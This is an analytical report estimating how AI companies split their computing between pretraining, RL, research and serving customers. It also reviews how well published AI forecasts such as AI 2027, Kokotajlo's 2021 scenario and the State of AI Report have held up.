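- Orion, a large model that OpenAI was reportedly developing, writes 5 trillion tokens. If it has the equivalent of 2 trillion weights, this takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- GPT-4o writes 500 trillion tokens. If it has 200 billion active weights, this takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

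If OpenAI keeps all of the tokens Orion generates but only about one in 16 of GPT-4o's after searching and grading, it has roughly 35 trillion tokens for post-training models such as o1 and o3. With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the same mixture, it would have about 70 trillion. Even 35 trillion is more than four times the 8 trillion synthetic tokens that DatologyAI generated for Trinity Large, and OpenAI has not confirmed generating data on that scale.

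### Why one estimate is 40% and another 10%

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing cost $6.8 billion in 2024, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The total consists of $3 billion for training, about $2 billion for research and $1.8 billion for running models for users. For research, the reports gave only $1 billion, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch doubled it, assuming the period was two years. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, Epoch combines them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

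Epoch then estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It put the final training runs of all these models at about $500 million in total, or roughly 10% of R&D. The $500 million excludes trial runs and models that never came out.

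The 10% and the supplement's 40% differ in two ways. Epoch leaves the cost of serving users out of the total, and it counts only final runs as training. Here are the figures as shares of all computing:

| What counts as training | Share of OpenAI's computing in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Training runs in the supplement | 40% |
| Spending reported as training ($3 billion) | 44% |
| Final runs of released models ($0.5 billion) | 7% |

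With a broad definition of training, the two estimates nearly agree, so differing definitions could explain the whole gap. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dean also relied on press reports about OpenAI's costs. His examples also account for only part of the 40%. A pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months and RL on the same number for two and a half months use 650,000 of the 3 million chip-months, or 22%. Smaller models, failed runs and unreleased models would have to make up the rest.

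The estimates of RL differ more. At 20% utilisation, the supplement's two and a half months of RL would take 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that each of OpenAI's reasoning models needed 1% to 30% more computing than the model it was built on. It estimated that training GPT-4o took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a reasoning model built on it would need at most an extra 1.5 × 10²⁵. The supplement's figure is almost nine times that, but it covers several models and presumably experiments too, so differing definitions may explain some of this gap as well. OpenAI has not disclosed either number.

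### Other companies and later years

Epoch has since found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on R&D computing when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of the models each company had released:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
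|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is higher mainly because of its video models. Without them it would be at least 12.2%, and possibly more, because the total still includes the cost of developing those models. A company behind the frontier might also need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has worked for others. Denain and Wu think that MiniMax's figure fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and that three companies are too few to settle the question.

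Experiments may already use far more computing power than the 4% to 6% in the supplement's table for 2024 to 2026. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, or two-thirds of its computing costs, on R&D other than final training runs. Much of the computing power that the supplement counts as training probably went to experiments. If so, the large increase in experiments that it forecasts for 2027 would partly continue what companies were already doing.

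The share used to serve customers is easier to check. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of this, and training, research and internal use at least 66%. The supplement's figures for 2026 are close to these, at 28% and 70%.

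The supplement's estimate for 2025, that 30% of computing power went to serving customers, was less accurate. Anthropic's share was up to 44% in the first half of that year. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and running models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but leaked accounts suggest that R&D may have used more than half. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft, its main cloud provider. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's total cloud bill for the year at $16.3 billion. If the Microsoft payments were all part of that bill, R&D accounted for at least 65% of it, close to the supplement's 68%.

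None of these figures separates pretraining from post-training. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic manages its computing power as a single resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

### What developers have said about RL and pretraining

Developers have occasionally compared the size of their RL or post-training with something else, but they haven't all made the same comparison:

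| Model | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | RL was about 18% of pretraining | FLOP, partly estimated by outsiders |
| OpenAI's o3 | Ten times as much training compute as o1 | One reasoning model against another |
| xAI's Grok 4 | RL on the scale of pretraining | Unit not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training was more than 10% of pretraining | Cost of all post-training |
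| K2-Horizon, largest model | Imitation stage was about 2% of pretraining | Tokens, without RL |

The figure for R1 is the compute used in its RL stage, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, divided by the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

OpenAI's statement about o3 doesn't give the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. If the earlier rough figure of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for o3's RL is right, and OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, RL used between 12% and 60% as much compute as pretraining, based on Epoch's range for GPT-4o. Both assumptions could be wrong.

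xAI's claim about Grok 4, from July 2025, is the closest to the supplement's equal split for that year. Its meaning depends on whether xAI was counting chip time or operations, because RL makes poorer use of chips. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and, in their main text, 5% to 20% for RL. Their appendix has only 1% to 10% for RL. If a company gave equal chip time to both, at 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, its RL would perform only 40% as many operations.

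The same problem affects the supplement's table. In 2026, post-training gets one and a half times as many chips as pretraining, but at the supplement's own rates of 20% for post-training and 35% for pretraining, it would perform about 14% fewer FLOP. A company that divided its chips this way could therefore correctly report using more FLOP for pretraining.

DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 is a minimum and covers imitation as well as RL. It shows that post-training was using substantial computing power at an open-weight developer by late 2025, though the figure is well below the equal split in the table. K2-Horizon's 2% is a poor guide to computing power because it leaves out RL, where a model may generate many tokens for each one it learns from.

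There is little public information about how the leading companies divide their computing power in 2026. Anthropic's documents on Claude Opus 5 don't state how much computing power any stage of training used, and OpenAI did not publish the size of the large RL run it put on hold. The forecast that post-training would overtake pretraining in 2026 could be right, but no public information confirms it.

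### The end of large pretraining runs

Dean forecasts no large pretraining runs in 2027. He expects the leading company to keep post-training the large model it pretrained in 2026 instead. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add 10²⁸ FLOP to Agent-2's training.

The forecast doesn't define "large", but the table suggests a threshold. It allots about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP to pretraining in all of 2027, compared with 6.4 × 10²⁷ in 2026. A single pretraining run of more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the leading company in 2027 would exceed that total. Smaller runs would be compatible with the forecast, even if they were several times larger than the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run that the supplement describes for 2024.

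The reasons for this forecast depend on other events in the story. By 2027, AI does much of OpenBrain's research, and new chips are more useful for running AI researchers and their experiments than for another round of pretraining. Spreading training over more sites would also be a security risk, because the weights would have to be copied to more places. A company whose models can't yet do most of its research has much less reason to stop pretraining, although a shortage of good text could still push it that way.

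Developers were still pretraining new models in 2026, as the supplement expected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated from its active weights and training tokens, and the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10²⁴. These runs are far too small to test a forecast about the leading company, and the leading American companies don't publish figures for their own runs.

The best evidence about 2027 is that Anthropic still plans to pretrain its next model, though it has postponed this to January or later. Dean writes that his "leading AI company" can mean any of the top one to three, so a large pretraining run at Anthropic would count against his forecast. That run would not be decisive if another company were ahead and had stopped pretraining. Anthropic may also pretrain only a fairly small model.

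A company could still be doing large pretraining runs even if pretraining's share of its computing power fell to 3%. If its computing power quadrupled from 2026 to 2027 and it did the same amount of pretraining, the share would fall from 16% to 4%. Outsiders would need to know the size of the runs as well as the company's computing budget to distinguish this from the supplement's forecast, in which pretraining shrinks by two-thirds.

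## How earlier forecasts have fared

Most of the training predictions in *AI 2027* are for January 2027 or later, but graders have already scored its predictions for 2025 and early 2026, along with several older forecasts. Few graders assessed the training predictions separately, so readers have to pick them out of much longer lists.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* covers the parts of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario set in 2022 to 2024. The evaluator found 35 predictions in them:

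| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The evaluation lists totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong predictions, but its yearly rows add up to 9 and 7, and only the yearly sums are consistent with a total of 35 predictions. The share that was right fell each year, which isn't surprising because each year of the story builds on the one before.

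The evaluator also scored each prediction for correctness and difficulty. Correctness ran from 0 (clearly wrong) to 2 (clearly right), with 1 for an ambiguous result or a near miss. Difficulty ran from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The product of the two scores is called "smartness". Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness, although the correctness scores in the table average 1.34 (47/35). In an earlier study with the same scales, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 and 2.50, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

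The difficulty scale gives 2 points for correctly predicting what everybody already knew and 10 for a correct prediction of the hardest kind. A wrong prediction scores 0 however reckless it was, so the scale favours risky predictions. Somebody with a 25% chance of being right about the hardest kind of claim can expect 2.5 points, more than for stating the obvious.

The evaluator graded mostly by intuition, spending about an hour in total and less than two minutes per prediction, and changed several scores after comments from Lifland. Scores from OpenAI's o3-mini, which graded without web search, differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.75 points on the two-point correctness scale.

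The evaluator thought specific technical claims had done better than claims about society. One of the predictions that most impressed the evaluator was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The evaluator first compared this with DeepSeek-V3, which used about one-fourteenth as much, and then, at a reader's suggestion, with xAI's Grok-2, which used 3 × 10²⁵. Another was that no models in 2024 would be substantially bigger than those of 2023. But when Collier reviewed the scenario with Kokotajlo in 2026, she counted this prediction as a miss because developers had trained some bigger models, and he agreed.

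In that interview, Kokotajlo assessed his forecasts without scoring them. He thinks he correctly predicted the sequence from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that write "notes to self" before answering, and then to agents. He thinks he was lucky with the exact years. He counts his predictions about chip factories and AI propaganda as misses, along with his prediction that video games would be the way to train agents.

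In Kokotajlo's story, developers in 2025 also lose interest in bigger models and instead have models run longer before they answer, which is close to what happened with reasoning models. But in the story's 2024, the notes still work much less well than developers had hoped, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that RL could make the notes work well. So he identified the method but underestimated it, which fits the evaluator's view that the story was too pessimistic about what models could do.

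Kokotajlo told Collier that the weight this record should carry in judging *AI 2027* is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The newer scenario covers a shorter period but contains more new technical steps, including online learning, large groups of cooperating agents and new model designs.

### How fast reality has followed AI 2027

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) introduced a pace multiplier, which measures how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means exactly on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. A simple version is

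pace = time a change takes in the scenario / time it takes in reality

For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June, after two months. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at 2/6, or about 0.33, of the scenario's pace. A private company's official valuation usually changes only when investors buy shares, so a grader who had checked in September might have found no progress.

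When a forecast gives a test score for a certain date, a grader can instead divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or a pace of 0.19. The target may have been close to the highest score a model could fairly achieve. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training.

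Other quantities were closer to the forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that models could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the authors' 2025 timelines model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published curve, which contained an error.

AI Futures Project puts the overall pace at roughly 65%. It averaged the predictions within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Taking the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 are about compute, and it was less sure what a given amount of compute would achieve than how much companies would have.

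None of the quantities they discuss measures what models were trained on, but three of their verdicts concern training:

- Frequent retraining. The authors judged this correct because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably different continuations of one base model. Outsiders generally believe this, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.
- Compute growth. This was mostly on pace.
- The largest training run. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They call their uncertainty about this extremely wide.

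If the last two are right, the leading companies got the chips they were expected to get but didn't use many more of them in a single training run. This would fit the evidence that final training runs use only a small part of companies' R&D computing. It would also mean that Kokotajlo's 2021 prediction about bigger models was roughly right, but a year early.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as its main figure. The increase from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up, because AI Futures Project had removed some predictions from the set. These were the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It thought the early-2026 part of the scenario, on automated coding, had matched reality closely, but the mid-2026 part, in which China brings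 its AI projects together, had not. Its list of posts up to 2 October includes no later regrading.

Dividing the time since publication by the multiplier gives adjusted dates for the scenario. OpenBrain is training Agent-2 in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 32 months and happen in December 2027. At 75% it would happen in August 2027, and at 90% in March 2027. But training methods may change faster or slower than revenue and benchmark scores. Cursor was already updating a model every few hours in 2025, while recordings of people at work may never become as important as they are in the scenario.

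The authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates, so a pace below 1 also doesn't show that those forecasts were too early. In spring 2026, after the 65% result, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland notes in the August update that they still assume in their timelines model that data and algorithms progress in step. He guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast dates a bit later, at least if companies can't fully rely on synthetic data.

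Outsiders have also assessed the scenario. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found reality only about one month behind the scenario, a more favorable assessment than the authors' own. By spring 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 14 of 53 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as just emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of the total, 61% if we leave out the untestable predictions, and 87% if we also leave out the emerging ones.

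*AI 2027 Tracker* finds that most capabilities are arriving later than *AI 2027* predicted, but that risks are arriving earlier. In one of its examples, *AI 2027* predicted that training a model in environments for coding and web browsing would also make it good at hacking. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security holes, and that this skill was a side effect of training in coding and reasoning. The tracker places this about a year ahead of the scenario.

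### Aschenbrenner's essay

The main scorecards of *Situational Awareness* rate Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology above those about politics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) counts eight confirmed predictions about technology and infrastructure, and eight failed ones, including a voluntary merger of AI companies and tighter export controls. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) used Claude to check the essay's claims and Gemini to criticise the results. The clearest miss it found was revenue, which Aschenbrenner had expected to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, while the best figure in March was $60 billion. One commenter thought that missing by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, and the scorecard's author agreed that the low rating seemed a bit harsh.

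Aschenbrenner predicted that models would spend far longer reasoning about each answer, which is the most important training prediction that Dubach discusses. OpenAI released a first version of o1, which it had trained with RL to do this, three months after his essay came out. However, Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and wrote that companies were already developing such methods, so he may have been reporting on research in progress as much as making a forecast.

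A commenter on *How did Leopold do?* who keeps a separate scorecard rates three predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay as on track, two as undecided and one as wrong. The commenter counts the prediction that open models would fade as wrong because the best are only about three to six months behind the leaders. Aschenbrenner also expected the leading companies' methods to stay secret, but the developers of open models have published many of their own, which helps outsiders check forecasts about training.

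### Nine years of the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's report grades them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The newest grades, in the 2026 report, are among the worst, with 2 hits, 5 partly right and 3 misses.

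The full list, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), includes nine predictions closely related to training:

| Made in | Prediction | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | DeepMind learns StarCraft by RL | Hit | AlphaStar beat a top player 5–0 |
| 2020 | First model with 10 trillion weights | Hit | Microsoft demonstrated training for up to 32 trillion |
| 2021 | Transformers help RL agents beat people at complex games | Hit | Two projects made progress in this direction |
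| 2022 | A leading model trains on ten times as much data as Chinchilla | Hit | GPT-4 reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, against 1.4 trillion |
| 2022 | DeepMind trains an RL model with 10 billion weights on several kinds of data | Miss | No published research of this kind |
| 2022 | A site with user-generated content sells it for training | Hit | OpenAI licensed data from Shutterstock |
| 2023 | Somebody spends over $1 billion training one model | Miss | Not yet |
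| 2023 | Self-improving agents far surpass earlier results in a complex environment | Miss | Not yet |
| 2024 | Developers change how they collect data because of court cases | Hit | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors; OpenAI's paid content deals |

Six of the nine forecasts are hits, which is better than the overall record, but four of those six verdicts are generous. Microsoft's demonstration wasn't a finished model, another forecast got credit for progress towards a result that hadn't been reached, 13 trillion is 9.3 times 1.4 trillion, and a settlement doesn't by itself change how a company collects data. Counting those four as partly right, with half credit each, would lower the score from 67% to 44%.

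The State of AI Report attributes many of its misses to timing. For example, it describes its prediction of a $1 billion training run as correct but too early. It still counts the prediction as a miss, which is the right rule for a forecast with a deadline.

One prediction for 2027 is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. This is a good test of continual learning because it specifies how large the improvement will be and how long it will take, and outsiders could check it without knowing how the company trained the agent.

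### How reliable the grades are

*AI 2027* and the State of AI Report graded their own forecasts, and Kokotajlo reviewed his own 2021 scenario. There is little sign that self-grading made the results much too favourable. For *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project chose the lower of its two averages. An outside reader called the State of AI Report's score of 5 out of 10 in 2025 tough but fair. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) says the report could have claimed 7.

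The larger problem is how much freedom every grader has. AI Futures Project's 15 results give a pace of anywhere from 58% to 84%, depending on how the authors combine them. They also had to decide which predictions to include. A reader of the August update argued that they should exclude public interest in AI, their biggest miss, because it doesn't affect how fast AI progresses. Excluding it would have raised the measured pace.

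Vague wording gives graders even more freedom. "Frequently updated" fits both daily updates and new versions every few months, and graders disagreed about "substantially bigger" models. Even a forecast that sounds precise can be hard to grade. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's earlier prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August he thought the prediction had clearly failed, but when he checked, he found the case more ambiguous.

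Some predictions described things that were already happening. *AI 2027* describes a company using AI models to train another model to follow a written set of rules. AI Futures Project admits that this was already true at publication, which made it an easy prediction. Much of the passage about synthetic data was also already true by then.

Company secrecy particularly affects predictions about training, because the verdict may depend on what a grader assumes when there is no information. The State of AI Report counted a prediction that DeepMind would train a large RL model as a miss because DeepMind had published nothing about one, though it could have trained one privately. But the report counted a prediction about GPT-4's training data as a hit based on an unconfirmed report.

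### What a fair baseline would look like

A score of 48% or 65% means little without a baseline. State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong one because most of its predictions were for unlikely events. If each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, about 14 of the 69 would be expected to, so 33 would be an excellent result. If each had a 50% chance, 33 would be slightly worse than guessing. The report doesn't publish probabilities for its predictions, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

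For benchmarks and revenue, a survey by AI Digest provides a partial baseline. It asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to forecast the following year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. The last column of this table divides the actual gain by the predicted gain, as in the SWE-bench example:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
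|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

The survey's respondents slightly underestimated progress on most benchmarks. The survey and *AI 2027* covered mostly different things, so this doesn't show that the survey was better overall. Both were too optimistic about SWE-bench, which suggests that the scenario's error there was common. *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast for the leading company was only about 10% too low, whereas the respondents predicted $16 billion for three companies that reached $30.4 billion. However, *AI 2027* was written with about three more months of information. Half of the respondents also expected AI to outperform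 people at every task by 2030, so they weren't a neutral group.

The survey didn't ask about training methods, where a fair baseline needs more preparation. Before the deadline, forecasters would have to turn each claim into a question with a clear threshold and give it a probability. A simple rival forecast would assume that methods already in use will continue and that new ones are unlikely to appear on time. The Brier score can then compare the two. It is the average of

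(p − o)²

where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an author makes five claims about training, two about methods already in use and three about new ones. The author and a rival forecaster both give each old method a 90% chance of continuing, and both methods do continue. The author gives each new method a 60% chance, and the rival gives each 20%.

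| New methods that arrive on time | Author's claims that come true | Author's Brier score | Rival's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

In the first case, the forecaster gets most of the claims right and still does worse than someone who expects little change. One more correct claim would reverse that result, so a convincing comparison would need many more than five claims. Other forecasters should also answer the same questions at the same time, because someone who expects little change may be easy to beat in a field that changes quickly.

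### Which training predictions aged well

Predictions about the general direction of training have been the most accurate. Forecasters correctly expected models to reason for longer, companies to retrain existing models, and training data to grow and cost more. They also correctly predicted the link between coding practice and hacking. Broad predictions can come true in many ways, so they are easier to get right than predictions that name a company or a number.

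Forecasters did worse when they named the particular method, as Kokotajlo did with games. *2025 in AI predictions* (2025), a collection of many people's forecasts, has two similar cases. One forecaster expected that by October 2025 most developers would have abandoned Adam, the standard rule for updating a model's weights based on its errors. A newer rule called Muon became popular, but the grader judged the forecast only partly correct. Another forecaster expected that within six months a small model would match GPT-4 while constantly updating its own weights, which didn't happen. According to the collection, people who make striking forecasts about the near future tend to expect fast progress, so its many failures may not be typical.

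Forecasts of dates and amounts have a mixed record. Epoch AI's first date for the exhaustion of good text passed without an obvious halt, but its forecast that growth in RL compute would slow was almost certainly right. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive came close on companies' spending and the price of computing. But in a review quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that she badly underestimated how quickly training methods would become more efficient, at 30% a year instead of 200%. After five years, the same result would need about a quarter of the original compute at 30% and less than half a percent at 200%. Her estimate relied mainly on one study of an older image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easiest improvements.
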